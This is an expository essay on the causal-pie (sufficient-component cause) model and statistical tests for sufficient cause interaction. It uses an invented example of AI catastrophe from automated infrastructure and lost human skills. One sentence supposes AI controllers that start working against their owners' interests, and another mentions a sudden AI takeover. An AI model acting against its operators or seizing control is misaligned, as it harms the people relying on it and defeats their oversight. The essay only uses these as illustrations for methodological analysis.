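# Limits of the causal-pie model for AI catastrophes that involve chance and unfold over years

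## How the causal-pie model works

The causal-pie model, or sufficient-component cause model, describes how several conditions together bring about an event. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman introduced it in 1976 to show how a disease can have many causes, none of them enough alone, and epidemiologists have taught and debated it ever since. The name comes from a diagram in which a circle stands for one complete way of falling ill and its slices stand for the conditions required. The person falls ill when the last slice is in place.

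The causal-pie model can be used outside medicine. *The causal pie model* (Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch, 2014) applies it to evolutionary biology and ecology. It also seems suited to AI catastrophes, since many accounts of them involve several things going wrong together. But the fit is awkward, because epidemiologists can compare thousands of patients, while an AI catastrophe would happen to a single world, perhaps over many years and perhaps partly by chance. How much of the model still applies depends on exactly what it assumes, so the definitions matter.

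### Component causes and sufficient causes

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, restate the model using a light switch. Flipping the switch seems to be the cause of the light, because it is usually the last change made and the light follows at once. But the light also needs power, sound wiring and a working bulb, so the switch does nothing if a storm has brought down the power lines. Flipping the switch is a component cause, one of a set of conditions that together bring about the outcome. The whole set is a sufficient cause, or causal pie, which is a minimal set of component causes that guarantees the outcome once all are present. "Minimal" means that if any one component is missing, the rest do not guarantee the outcome. Rothman's 1976 paper, quoted in *Educational note*, a survey of types of causes, also defines sufficiency as a guarantee: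 "A cause which inevitably produces the effect is sufficient."

Most outcomes have more than one pie, and a component may belong to one, several or all of them. Smoking is a component cause of lung cancer, but many smokers never develop the disease, so the pies that contain smoking must also contain other components, such as a genetic susceptibility. Nobody can list all of these, so epidemiologists give each pie one extra slice for its background factors, the unnamed conditions it needs besides the causes under study. If two smokers look alike on every measurement a doctor can take but only one falls ill, then under the model the difference is due to background factors.

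A pie needs all its slices, so blocking any one of them disables it, and people can prevent some cases of a disease without knowing its full mechanism. How strong a cause appears also depends on how common the other slices of its pie are. Wensink and colleagues illustrate this with phenylketonuria, a disease that occurs only in people with both a mutated gene and a diet containing a particular amino acid. On Earth everybody eats the amino acid, so genes explain all the variation in who is ill. On an imaginary planet where everyone has the mutation but diets differ, diet would explain all of it, even though the mechanism is the same.

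The philosopher J. L. Mackie had described much the same structure in 1965. In his account, what people ordinarily call a cause is one part of a larger set of conditions that together guarantee the result. The part is not enough by itself, but the set would not be enough without it. Other sets of conditions could also have produced the same result.

### Potential outcomes and response types

Causal pies describe mechanisms, but statisticians more often work with a simpler idea, the potential outcome. This is the outcome a unit would have if someone set a factor to a given value. A unit is whatever the outcome happens to, such as a person, a country or a whole possible world. If a factor is either present or absent, each unit has two potential outcomes, and an observer sees only the one that matches what actually happened. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, follow an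 older usage in calling this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Two potential outcomes, each a yes or a no, allow four response types:

- doomed: the outcome occurs with the factor and without it;
- causal: the outcome occurs only with the factor;
- preventive: the outcome occurs only without the factor;
- immune: the outcome does not occur either way.

Every unit has exactly one response type, but the type does not reveal which pies are at work. Suzuki (2025), in *Unraveling Causality*, shows why for a single factor E. Three kinds of pie are possible: one that needs E, one that needs the absence of E, and one to which E is irrelevant. Let C1 be the background factors of the pie to which E is irrelevant, C2 those of the pie that needs E, and C3 those of the pie that needs E to be absent. Each takes the value 1 if the unit has them and 0 if it does not. Then the potential outcomes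 with E (Y1) and without E (Y0) are

Y1 = max(C1, C2) and Y0 = max(C1, C3).

A unit with E has the outcome if it has C1 or C2, and a unit without E has it if it has C1 or C3. Five of the eight combinations of the three background factors make a unit doomed. These are the four that include C1 and the one that has C2 and C3 but not C1. Causal, preventive and immune units correspond to one combination each.

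If a unit has C2 and C3 but not C1, the outcome occurs whether or not the unit is exposed to E. With exposure, it occurs through the pie that contains E, and without exposure, it occurs through the pie that requires E to be absent. E is therefore part of the mechanism that produces the outcome in the exposed unit, even though it makes no difference to whether the outcome occurs.

With more factors, too, knowing what would happen to a unit under every setting may not determine its pies. A model with k yes-or-no factors implies 2^k potential outcomes for each unit, one for every way of setting the factors. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012) prove in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* that for any list of potential outcomes, at least one set of pies reproduces it. Usually several sets do. In one of their examples, a unit has the outcome when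 exactly one of X2 and X3 is present, whatever X1 is, and also when X1, X2 and X3 are all present. Two pies cover the cases with exactly one of X2 and X3. Either a pie made of X1 and X2 or a pie made of X1 and X3 covers the case with all three present, and the potential outcomes are the same either way.

*Causal inference based on counterfactuals* concludes that the pie model is more useful for clarifying concepts than for drawing inferences from data. That goes a little too far, because for some patterns of potential outcomes, every possible set of pies has the same two factors together in at least one pie, and statisticians can test for this. But it is a fair warning against drawing a single pie and treating it as the mechanism.

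### An example with two factors

The following example and its numbers are invented. Factor A is that AI systems run critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water supply, and factor B is that people can no longer run it without AI. Either factor can occur without the other. A country might hand the controls to AI systems while keeping trained crews in reserve, which is A without B, or it might keep human operators at the controls who can't do the job without AI advice, which is B without A. The unit is a whole possible world, and the risk is measured over a time horizon of ten years. The risk of catastrophe is 0.02 with neither factor, 0.10 with A alone, 0.15 with B alone and 0.40 with both.

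*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes decisive catastrophes, caused by one sudden event such as an AI takeover, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller AI-related harms weaken a society's resilience until some trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. The example could be either kind, since A and B could make possible a takeover in an afternoon or a decade of worsening failures.

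Nine kinds of pie could contribute to the four risks, because a pie can require A to be present, require A to be absent, or not involve A, and the same goes for B. Monotonicity, the assumption that a factor never prevents the outcome in any unit, rules out pies that require that factor to be absent. If it holds for both A and B, four kinds remain.

One contains neither A nor B: a small group uses AI to design a pathogen and releases it. In a pie with A alone, automated controllers on many grids react to the same false signal and burn out equipment before the reserve crews can step in. In a pie with B alone, an attack takes the AI advisers offline and the operators cannot keep the system stable. The pie with both A and B might have controllers that start to work against their owners' interests, in a country where nobody is left who can run the plants by hand. Each pie also has its slice of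 background factors, and the risks depend on how many worlds have the right ones. Here is one way of getting the four numbers, counted over 100 imagined worlds:

| Pie | Worlds with the background factors for this pie and no other |
|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | 2 |
| A alone | 8 |
| B alone | 13 |
| A and B together | 17 |

With neither factor, only the 2 worlds in the top row suffer a catastrophe. Adding A alone raises the number to 2 + 8 = 10, and adding B alone raises it to 2 + 13 = 15. With both factors, the worlds in all four rows suffer a catastrophe, for a total of 40.

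Other splits give the same four risks. Suppose the 8 worlds ready for the A pie are all among the 13 ready for the B pie. Then the pies with at most one of the two factors cover only 15 worlds, and the joint pie has to cover the other 25.

Response types are just as hard to infer from the risks. In worlds where B holds, A raises the risk from 0.15 to 0.40. If A never prevents a catastrophe, 15 of every 100 such worlds are doomed, 25 are causal and 60 are immune. But an AI controller might well stop some disasters that human operators would have missed. A mixture of 10 doomed, 30 causal, 5 preventive and 55 immune worlds produces the same two risks.

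### Why the shares add up to more than 100%

The excess fraction is the share of a risk that would vanish if one factor were absent. In worlds with both A and B, the risk is 0.40. Without A it would fall to 0.15, so the excess fraction for A is (0.40 − 0.15) / 0.40 = 62.5%. Without B it would fall to 0.10, so the excess fraction for B is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 75%. The two fractions add up to 137.5%.

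The table shows where the surplus comes from. Removing A prevents the catastrophe in the 8 worlds of the A pie and the 17 of the joint pie, 25 in all. Removing B prevents it in the 13 worlds of the B pie and the same 17, 30 in all. The joint-pie worlds are counted both times because removing either factor prevents their catastrophes. However the pies are rearranged, at least 15 worlds must be counted twice, because 25 and 30 add up to 55 and only 40 worlds have a catastrophe.

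Each case of a disease has many causes and can count towards all of them, so the percentages attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, with no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Per 100,000 person-years, there is 1 case among people who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. In this last group, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 (67%). They use the example to correct a mistake made in a real dispute. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that as much as 40% of cancer was due to exposures at work. Some opponents replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for most cancer, leaving far less than 40% for work. This reply wrongly assumed that the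 percentages could not add up to more than 100%. Wensink and colleagues adapt Rothman's light-switch example to a system with five indispensable parts, and speak of "500% causality". Similarly, if lost human skills account for 75% of a risk from AI, other causes can still account for more than 25%.

An excess fraction also depends on the time horizon. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, explain that a case counts only if, without the factor, the outcome would not have occurred by the end of the study period. In a world where the A pie causes a catastrophe in year three and the B pie would have done so in year eight, A is a cause by Rothman and Greenland's definition, because without A the catastrophe would have come later. But if the study period includes year eight, that world adds nothing to the excess fraction for A.

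### Three assumptions

This arithmetic assumes that causation is deterministic, that each factor is either present or absent, and that the factors have no order in time. Critics of the model dispute all three assumptions.

Determinism means that a complete pie guarantees its outcome. Wensink and colleagues point out that probabilities can still come in because component causes may be present or absent by chance. In the example, a risk of 0.40 therefore means that 40 in 100 worlds with A and B have background factors that complete some pie, and that the other 60, given their background factors, were never going to suffer a catastrophe in those ten years. It does not mean that each world faces a 40% chance. Anyone who thinks that two worlds alike in every respect could still have different outcomes has to reject this reading.

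The model also treats the outcome and every component as a yes or a no, but B clearly comes in degrees. Crews might need an hour to get a power station going by hand, or a month, or they might manage it for only half the stations. Rothman and Greenland raise a similar problem with "smoking", which they find too vague for a causal description until someone specifies the type of smoke, the manner and frequency of inhaling, and the onset and duration of the habit. Those details make the yes-or-no condition more precise but don't turn it into a scale.

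Finally, a pie doesn't show when its components occurred or in what order. Rothman and Greenland describe a person whose head injury leaves a permanent problem with balance and who, many years later, falls on an icy path and breaks a hip. The injury and the ice belong to the same pie although years separate them, so the model allows for long delays. But for A and B, the order could matter a great deal. If AI systems take over a grid while experienced crews still work there, the crews may notice and repair years of faults before they retire. If the crews have already left, nobody is there to notice the faults. The pie has the same two components in either case, because A and B are both in place at the end.

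## Testing whether two causes share a mechanism

If the three assumptions hold, researchers can use the causal-pie model to test statistically whether two factors work together in at least one pie. The test compares the risk of an outcome with neither factor, with each alone and with both. It can sometimes prove that the factors work together, even if researchers don't know what else the pie contains. The test came out of a long argument among epidemiologists about what it means for two causes to interact.

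### Sixteen response patterns and nine kinds of pie

With one yes-or-no factor, a unit has four possible response types. With two factors it has 16, because there are four settings (neither factor, A alone, B alone, both) and the outcome may or may not occur under each. *Causal and preventive interdependence* (Miettinen, 1982) defined two ways in which causes can depend on each other. Synergism means that some cases need both factors, and antagonism means that at least one factor can block what the other would do alone.

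Greenland and Poole (1988), in *Invariants and noninvariants in the concept of interdependent effects*, showed that these definitions depend on which value of a factor counts as its absence. Suppose a catastrophe occurs only when AI systems run critical infrastructure (A) and people can no longer run it without AI (B). In terms of A and B, this is synergism. Someone else might describe the same world using A and the opposite of B, that people can still run the infrastructure themselves. AI control is then enough to cause the catastrophe unless human skill blocks it, which counts as antagonism.

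Pies are less sensitive to how the factors are labeled. Greenland and Poole mapped the 16 patterns onto nine kinds of pie, the same nine that could contribute to the risks in the invented example. Four of these involve both factors, each either present or absent. Swapping B for its opposite turns a pie with A and B into a pie with A and the absence of the new factor, but the pie still involves both factors.

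### Sufficient cause interaction

If two causes share a mechanism when they appear together in a pie, the potential outcomes don't always determine whether A and B share a mechanism. Several sets of pies can fit the same outcomes, and A and B may share a pie in one set but not in another. Suppose a catastrophe occurs whenever AI systems run the infrastructure (A), whether or not people have lost the skills to run it themselves (B). A single pie with A and some background factors accounts for this. So do two pies. In the first, which contains A and B, an AI controller fails and nobody can take over. In the second, which contains A and the absence of B, skilled crews try to take over, and their commands clash with the controller's and wreck the equipment. If the background factors for both pies are present, AI control leads to catastrophe whether or not people have kept their skills, just as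 with the single pie.

VanderWeele and Robins (2008) avoid this problem with a stricter concept in *Empirical and counterfactual conditions for sufficient cause interactions*. Two factors have a sufficient cause interaction if they appear together in at least one pie in every set of pies that fits the potential outcomes. A and B have no such interaction in the world just described, because the single pie with A fits the potential outcomes without including B.

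One can apply this definition without listing all the sets. VanderWeele and Richardson prove that A and B have a sufficient cause interaction exactly when at least one unit would have the outcome with both factors but not with either one alone. I call this the joint pattern. VanderWeele (2012) calls it mechanistic interaction and examines the evidence for it in people infected with two diarrhoea-causing pathogens at once.

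The proof for two factors starts with a unit that shows the joint pattern. The outcome occurs when both factors are present, so some pie must then be complete. If that pie did not need B, it would also be complete with A alone, and the outcome would occur with A alone, which it does not. By the same reasoning, the pie needs A. Conversely, if no unit shows the joint pattern, then whenever both factors together bring about the outcome, one of them alone would do so too. A pie containing only that one of the two can cover the case, so we can draw a full set of pies in which A and B never appear together.

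Only two of the 16 response patterns are joint patterns. They differ in what happens with neither factor, which the definition leaves open.

### Deriving the test

The test uses averages because nobody can observe all four potential outcomes of a single unit, and so nobody can identify a unit that shows the joint pattern. Let D11, D10, D01 and D00 be a unit's outcomes with both factors, with A alone, with B alone and with neither, where 1 means the outcome occurs and 0 means it does not. Let R11, R10, R01 and R00 be the corresponding risks, which are the averages of these values over all units.

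1. Suppose that no unit shows the joint pattern. Then every unit that has the outcome with both factors also has it with at least one of them alone.
2. It follows that D11 ≤ D10 + D01 for every unit. If D11 is 0, this is trivially true, and if D11 is 1, at least one of the terms on the right is 1.
3. An inequality that holds for every unit also holds for the average, so R11 ≤ R10 + R01.
4. If the data show instead that R11 > R10 + R01, the supposition was false. At least one unit shows the joint pattern, and A and B share a pie in every set of pies that fits.

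The condition in step 4, known as the excess-risk condition, is the same as R11 − R10 − R01 > 0. In the invented example, the left side is 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.15 = 0.15, so the condition holds.

The size of the excess gives a lower bound on the share of units with the joint pattern. For a single unit, D11 − D10 − D01 is 1 if the unit shows the joint pattern and 0 or less otherwise, so the average can't be larger than that share. In the example, at least 15 of every 100 worlds would suffer a catastrophe with A and B together but not with either one alone.

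A few of these worlds might also suffer a catastrophe with neither factor, so they don't necessarily need both. VanderWeele and Richardson give a genetic example. A protein that produces some trait appears when a person inherits a variant gene from both parents or from neither, but not when they inherit a single copy. Such a person shows the joint pattern, yet the only mechanism involved also operates when both variants are absent. Excluding such cases requires subtracting the risk with neither factor as well. In the catastrophe example this gives 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.13, so in at least 13 of every 100 worlds the catastrophe occurs only with both factors.

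The excess-risk condition can also be stated in terms of excess fractions. The excess fractions for A and B add up to more than 100% exactly when R11 is larger than R10 + R01. In the example, their sum exceeds 100% by 37.5 percentage points, and 0.15 is 37.5% of 0.40. The surplus that confused people in the dispute over cancer at work is therefore evidence of a shared pie.

### A weaker condition under monotonicity

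Epidemiologists had an easier test before 2008, but it relied on monotonicity. If neither A nor B ever prevents the outcome in any unit, only six of the 16 patterns remain. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, describe these patterns for smoking and asbestos as causes of lung cancer. Here they are for A and B, with the amount that one unit of each type contributes to two versions of the test:

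| Type | D00 | D10 | D01 | D11 | D11 − D10 − D01 | D11 − D10 − D01 + D00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immune | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Doomed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

Only units that need both factors have a positive value in either of the last two columns, so if R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 > 0, some units need both. This condition, called superadditivity, is weaker because doomed units no longer lower the total. It means that the two factors together raise the risk above the baseline by more than the sum of what each adds alone.

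In the example, 0.40 − 0.10 − 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17. According to the table, this is the share of worlds that need both factors minus the share in which either is enough. The second share is at most 0.08, because A alone raises the risk by that much. Under monotonicity, between 17 and 25 of every 100 worlds therefore need both factors. These limits are also the two sizes of the joint pie in the earlier ways of splitting up the example.

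Monotonicity is a strong assumption because it has to hold for every unit, and a factor that raises the average risk may still protect some units. Luo and colleagues note that data can sometimes contradict the assumption but cannot directly confirm it. It may be reasonable for smoking and lung cancer, but it is doubtful for AI systems that run infrastructure, since they may also prevent some disasters. The example passes the excess-risk condition, so the conclusion that A and B share a pie doesn't depend on monotonicity.

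Both versions of the test differ from looking for an interaction in a regression model. Such models often include a product term, which measures how far the joint effect departs from what the separate effects would predict. That prediction depends on whether the model adds effects or multiplies them. In the example, A adds 0.08 to the baseline of 0.02 and B adds 0.13, so an additive model predicts a joint risk of 0.23 and has a product term of +0.17. A makes the risk 5 times as high and B makes it 7.5 times as high, so a multiplicative model predicts a joint risk 37.5 times the baseline, or 0.75. The actual joint risk is only 0.40, so the product term in that model is negative, even though A and B must share a pie. Conversely, a product term in a regression does not imply a mechanism in which both causes take part, as VanderWeele and Robins (2009) point out in *Minimal Sufficient Causation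 and Directed Acyclic Graphs*.

### What the test assumes

The derivation treats the four risks as those that would result if someone set A and B for all units. Real data give the risks among units that happened to have each combination, and confounding can make the two differ. For example, rivalry between great powers might lead countries to automate quickly and let human skills lapse, and also make attacks on infrastructure more likely. Worlds with both A and B would then mostly be worlds with intense rivalry, and R11 could be high because of the rivalry alone. A randomised experiment avoids this problem. Without one, researchers have to measure the common causes and compare units that are alike in those respects. VanderWeele and Richardson show that it's enough for the condition to hold in one such group, for instance among worlds with little rivalry.

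The test also assumes no spillover, meaning that one unit's factors do not affect another unit's outcome. Vaccine trials can violate this assumption, because one person's vaccination may protect the people around them. If the units were countries, a fault in one country's automated grid could black out its neighbour, so the neighbour's outcome would not depend only on its own A and B.

The factors and the outcome have to be yes-or-no variables, and the potential outcomes have to be deterministic. Step 2 of the derivation relies on each D being exactly 0 or 1. Versions that allow chance need a different argument.

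The background factors must also be the same whatever values A and B take. Suppose hostile states attack automated grids more often than manual ones. Then "a hostile state attacks" is partly an effect of A, so it can't be a background factor, but "there is a hostile state that would attack an automated grid" could be.

The result also depends on which factors are studied. VanderWeele and Richardson construct a case in which two factors jointly produce a third, and the outcome depends only on the third. In an AI version, A and B might together lead operators to accept whatever AI systems recommend, and this habit might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If A and B are the only factors on the list, they have a sufficient cause interaction. If the habit is added to the list, a pie containing only the habit accounts for every case of the outcome, and A and B no longer have to appear together in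 a pie. VanderWeele and Richardson prove that adding factors cannot remove the interaction if the original factors do not influence the added ones.

### What a pass or a fail means

A and B can share a pie without acting on each other. In another genetic example from VanderWeele and Richardson, each of two normal genes makes a protein that blocks some trait, and the trait appears only if both proteins are missing. The variants of the two genes show the joint pattern, though each variant only removes one blocking protein and has no effect on the other variant.

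The AI example could easily work this way. Human operators might stop a chain of failures, and so might crews who can restart the plants by hand. A takes away one of these safeguards and B the other. For prevention, it makes little difference whether the joint pie describes an interaction between A and B or the loss of two separate safeguards, because restoring either safeguard would avert the catastrophe. The distinction matters more to someone looking for the mechanism, who might search for a process linking A to B when there isn't one.

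Failing the test is much less informative than passing it. *Biologic Interaction and Their Identification* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2006) describes its conditions as sufficient but not necessary for an interaction, and the table of six types shows why. Each unit for which either factor is enough cancels out one unit that needs both. For example, a different set of 100 worlds might include 10 that need both factors for a catastrophe, 10 that would suffer one with either factor, and 80 that are immune. The risk is then 0 with neither factor, 0.10 with A alone, 0.10 with B alone, and 0.20 with both. The joint risk equals the sum of the separate risks, so both versions of the test fail, although A and B share a pie in a tenth of all worlds.

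The same four risks would arise if 10 worlds needed A, 10 others needed B and none needed both, so the data can't distinguish the two cases. Miettinen wrote in 1982 that the correlation between units' susceptibilities to the two factors complicates what event rates can show about independence. If the same people tend to be vulnerable to both causes, their risks can add up even when there is true synergy.

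A better test on the same data would not help. VanderWeele and Richardson state that, unless monotonicity is assumed, the excess-risk condition is the only restriction that the absence of a sufficient cause interaction places on the data. Whenever the condition fails in every group of comparable units, some set of potential outcomes without an interaction fits the data exactly. So if R11 is lower than R10 + R01, a researcher may conclude that the data do not establish a shared pie, but not that the factors act separately.

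The condition is also hard to meet when either factor alone makes the outcome likely. If R10 and R01 add up to 1 or more, R11 would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. The test therefore works best for outcomes that are fairly rare unless both factors are present.

### More than two causes

The argument carries over to any number of causes. VanderWeele and Robins gave conditions for three in their 2008 paper, and VanderWeele and Richardson extended them to any number. For three factors the condition is

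R111 − R110 − R101 − R011 > 0,

where each digit shows whether the corresponding factor is present. If no pie needed all three factors, every unit with the outcome under all three would also have it after losing one of them, so R111 could not be larger than the sum of the three risks with one factor missing. This is a demanding standard. If every pair of factors gave a risk of 0.35, the sum would be 1.05, and the test could not succeed even if all three together made the outcome certain.

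Monotonicity helps here as well. With three monotone factors, a researcher may add back any two of the three risks with only one factor present. This gives three possible tests, and passing any one of them is enough. For more factors, each possible test corresponds to a way of linking the factors into a tree, a network that connects them all without loops. There are 16 such tests for four factors and 125 for five.

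VanderWeele and Richardson apply the three-factor tests to data that other researchers published in 1998 on 215 people with bladder cancer and 191 without it. The factors are smoking and particular variants of the genes NAT1 and NAT2. Because the study selected people by whether they had the disease, it can't measure risks directly, but it can measure odds ratios, which compare the odds of disease in one group with the odds in a reference group. For a rare disease, these are close to risk ratios, which can replace risks in the tests because dividing every risk by the same baseline doesn't change whether a test succeeds.

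Compared with non-smokers who had neither variant, the odds ratio was 6.3 for smokers with both variants, 3.4 for smokers with only the NAT1 variant, 2.6 for smokers with only the NAT2 variant and 1.3 for non-smokers with both. The excess is about 6.3 − 3.4 − 2.6 − 1.3 = −1.0, so without assuming monotonicity, the data give no sign of a pie that needs all three factors.

If all three factors are monotone, the three versions of the test give 1.21, 2.93 and 2.97. These are positive, as a shared pie would require, but their 95% confidence intervals all include zero. The interval for 1.21 runs from −3.83 to 6.26. If only two of the factors are assumed to be monotone, the estimates are smaller but still positive, and their intervals also include zero. VanderWeele and Richardson conclude that the sample is too small to establish the interaction with confidence. Only six patients were non-smokers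 with neither variant, and every odds ratio in the comparison depends on that group.

### How common is the shared pie?

The test can prove that a shared pie exists, but estimating how often it operates is harder. Lee (2017) explains in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* that four risks cannot determine how common nine kinds of pie are, so we can only set bounds. Sjölander and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with no extra assumptions, R11 − R10 − R01 is a lower bound on the share of units for which the shared pie is completed. In the example, this bound is 0.15.

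Lee aims for a higher bound by assuming no redundancy, which means that no two pies are completed at the same moment in the same unit. In any very short interval a unit then has at most 10 response types instead of 16, one for each kind of pie and one for no pie at all. Two pies may still be completed in the same unit at different times during the study. For two yes-or-no factors, Lee's lower bound is

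1 − (1 − R11) / ((1 − R10)(1 − R01)).

In the example this is 1 − 0.60 / (0.90 × 0.85), or about 0.216. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 0.90 with A alone and 0.85 with B alone. If the pies operate independently, a world with both factors avoids all the pies that need at most one of them with a probability of at least 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. The actual chance of avoiding a catastrophe with both factors is only 0.60, so the joint pie must be completed in at least about 21.6% of worlds to account for the difference.

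This explanation relies on independence, and the bound can fail without it. In the earlier table of 100 worlds, no world has the background factors for more than one pie, so two pies can never be completed at the same moment. Yet the joint pie covers only 17 worlds, fewer than the bound allows. Lee writes that the no-redundancy assumption can hold even if the arrivals of different pies depend strongly on each other. That is true, but the table shows that the bound needs more than this assumption. The bound holds if the pies are independent, or if worlds that are vulnerable to one pie tend to be vulnerable to others. The second condition may be realistic for AI catastrophes, since a badly governed world is probably fragile in several ways. If neither condition holds, 0.15 is the figure to trust.

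Lee's bound also counts some worlds where the outcome does not require both factors. For example, the B pie might have been completed later in the same ten years.

Lee applies the formula to a study of 4,897 people, 610 of whom had high blood pressure. The risk was 4.4% for people who were under 40 and not overweight, 14.7% for those who were 40 or older but not overweight, 11.1% for those who were overweight but under 40, and 27.2% for those who were both older and overweight. Subtracting the two middle risks from the risk for people with both factors gives a lower bound of 1.5% without any assumptions, and Lee's formula raises it to 4.1%. The lower confidence limit is zero, so sampling error could explain the result. A broader version of the bound covers all four kinds of pie that involve both factors in some form. It is 8.3%, with a lower confidence limit of 3.4%. This is evidence that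 age and weight share some pie, but it doesn't identify which kind.

Luo and colleagues note that monotonicity and the absence of confounding are not enough to determine how common each response type is, so they add a parametric statistical model and data on a further outcome, which may occur after the one under study. With these they estimate that 71% of lung cancers among smokers exposed to asbestos needed both causes, and that about 3% would have occurred with neither. In the AI example, monotonicity and the four risks establish only that, in worlds with both A and B, between 42.5% and 62.5% of the catastrophes needed both.

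## Determinism and versions of the model that allow chance

The excess-risk test relies on determinism. In the invented example, the joint risk of 0.40 then means that 40 in 100 worlds with A and B are certain to suffer a catastrophe and the rest are certain to escape. But an AI catastrophe might also involve chance. Whether a blackout spreads across a continent could depend on which engineer is on duty that night, and perhaps nothing about the world ten years earlier determines who that will be. Each world with A and B might then have the same 40% chance of catastrophe. Epidemiologists have debated these two interpretations because the same question arises for a smoker, who may or may not develop lung cancer.

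### The dispute in epidemiology

In the pie model, smokers who stay healthy must lack some hidden component. Olsen, in *What characterises a useful concept of causation in epidemiology?* (2003), disagreed with colleagues who wanted to abandon this assumption. Critics such as Karhausen, and Parascandola and Weed, had concluded that the causes epidemiologists study are purely probabilistic, meaning that a cause makes its effect more likely.

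Critics argue that nobody has identified most of the hidden components the pie model requires. Many known causes are weak, so the hidden ones would often have to matter more than the known ones, and researchers would have to believe in them without evidence. The probabilistic definition, under which a cause raises the probability of its effect, avoids this assumption. It still allows determinism, because a sufficient cause raises that probability to 1. Yellow fingers go along with a higher probability of lung cancer but don't cause it, so the definition must also require that a cause make the effect more likely than it would have been without the cause, with everything else the same.

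The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* says that a cause may not always lead to its effect, either because circumstances differ from case to case or because determinism itself fails. The pie model allows only for differing circumstances. If nothing determines an event, no set of conditions is sufficient for it, so nothing can be a component of a sufficient set. The entry adds that we have very strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, but no settled answer on whether the relationship is deterministic, since it depends on mutations that may happen by chance. Anyone who insists that causes must be deterministic would have to suspend judgement on whether smoking causes lung cancer.

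The standard defence of the pie model is that apparent chance is an unknown component. Olsen uses a traffic accident to show that an outcome can still be unpredictable under this view. The components might be bad weather, a driver on the phone and a car ahead that suddenly slows down. Each has its own history, and nobody could have predicted that they would come together. But if they all happened again in exactly the same order, there would be another accident.

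Olsen defends the model mainly as useful. He argues that a good concept of causation should make sense to the people who use epidemiology, explain results, suggest new research and produce few anomalies. People already know that turning a car key starts the engine only if there is fuel and the battery works, so they can understand why smoking harms only some smokers. Researchers who believe that the missing components exist will look for them, and Olsen thinks this search matters more than whether they ever find a complete set of causes. He concedes that for most diseases there is little evidence that the model fits, and that epidemiologists may be unwilling to accept its determinism.

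In *Determinism versus stochasticism*, a letter in reply, Tam and Lopman agree that the model has greatly helped in finding risk factors, but they call Olsen "rather hasty in accepting a deterministic future for epidemiology". They think the model's greatest problem is its picture of a person who gathers components one after another until disease invariably follows.

Olsen gives a reason to search as if determinism were true, which is weaker than a reason to believe it. The search also does not require determinism. Someone who thinks that worlds with A and B have a 40% chance of catastrophe can still ask whether some of them have a higher chance than others. A determinist differs only in expecting the search to continue until every risk is 0 or 1.

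That expectation makes little difference to a government choosing safeguards. Keeping human crews able to run the infrastructure removes B and cuts the average risk from 0.40 to 0.10, whether it prevents the catastrophe for certain in 30 of every 100 worlds or lowers the chance by 30 percentage points in every world. The expectation matters much more for what we can conclude about a single world, including whether A and B shared a mechanism there.

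### Formal and deep determinism

One can make any chancy outcome look deterministic by defining the background factors of a world as the list of its four potential outcomes, one for each setting of A and B. The outcome then follows from A, B and the list. But nobody could measure such a list, because we can observe only one of its four entries. The list also doesn't explain the outcome, since saying that a world collapsed because it was the kind of world that collapses when A and B are both present only repeats that it collapsed.

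Berzuini and Dawid (2013) call this formal determinism in *Deep determinism and the assessment of mechanistic interaction*. It is a mathematical rewriting and implies nothing about how the world behaves. Deep determinism is the claim that real conditions, measurable in principle, completely determine the outcome. In the AI example, these conditions might include bugs in the control software, hostile states with access to that software, and the number of spare transformers in storage. An observer who measured all of them in advance could predict the outcome with certainty under each setting of A and B.

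If an "unknown component" can be an entry in a list of potential outcomes, the standard defence always works but has no content. If the component has to be a real condition, the defence could be false, and its supporters need to argue for it case by case.

Berzuini and Dawid considered whether determinism was plausible in a study of people who had a heart attack between the ages of 40 and 45. Their medical experts were comfortable with deep determinism for the heart attack itself. A fairly small set of measurable conditions, such as inflamed arteries and abnormal clotting, could plausibly make one inevitable, depending also on obesity and physical activity. But the experts rejected determinism for body mass, which they saw as the result of a complex interaction between a person's genes, psychology, culture and surroundings. An AI catastrophe that takes ten years to develop looks more like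 body mass than like a heart attack, since it would depend on markets, elections and many people's decisions.

Determinism in physics would not settle the matter either. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, argues that a world can be deterministic in its finest details while a broader description of it remains chancy, with no real variable available to remove the chance. Suppose the number rolled on a die completely fixes some result, but a model records only whether the roll was a six. When it was not, the result is uncertain. One could try to remove the uncertainty by adding a variable for which of the other five numbers came up. But a separate variable in such a model must be able to take each of its values whatever the other variables are, and "which of the numbers one to five" describes nothing real when the roll is a six.

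Beckers rejects the objection that the modeller should have recorded the exact number from the start, because every known criterion for choosing the right variables already assumes determinism. He also points out that many useful concepts, such as "civil war" and "inflation", have no agreed translation into microscopic facts. The same is true of "people can no longer run the infrastructure without AI", and probably of "catastrophe".

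Events between the causes and the outcome can also involve chance. Suppose A and B change the odds of a war between great powers, which can lead to the catastrophe. If the war is partly a matter of chance, even given everything measurable beforehand, no background factor that exists before A and B can fix the outcome. Berzuini and Dawid therefore also require what they call full determinism, under which every intermediate event follows from its own causes without chance. Without it, their 2013 method can test whether A and B interact when the intermediate event is held fixed, for example in worlds without the war, but not whether they interact in their total effects.

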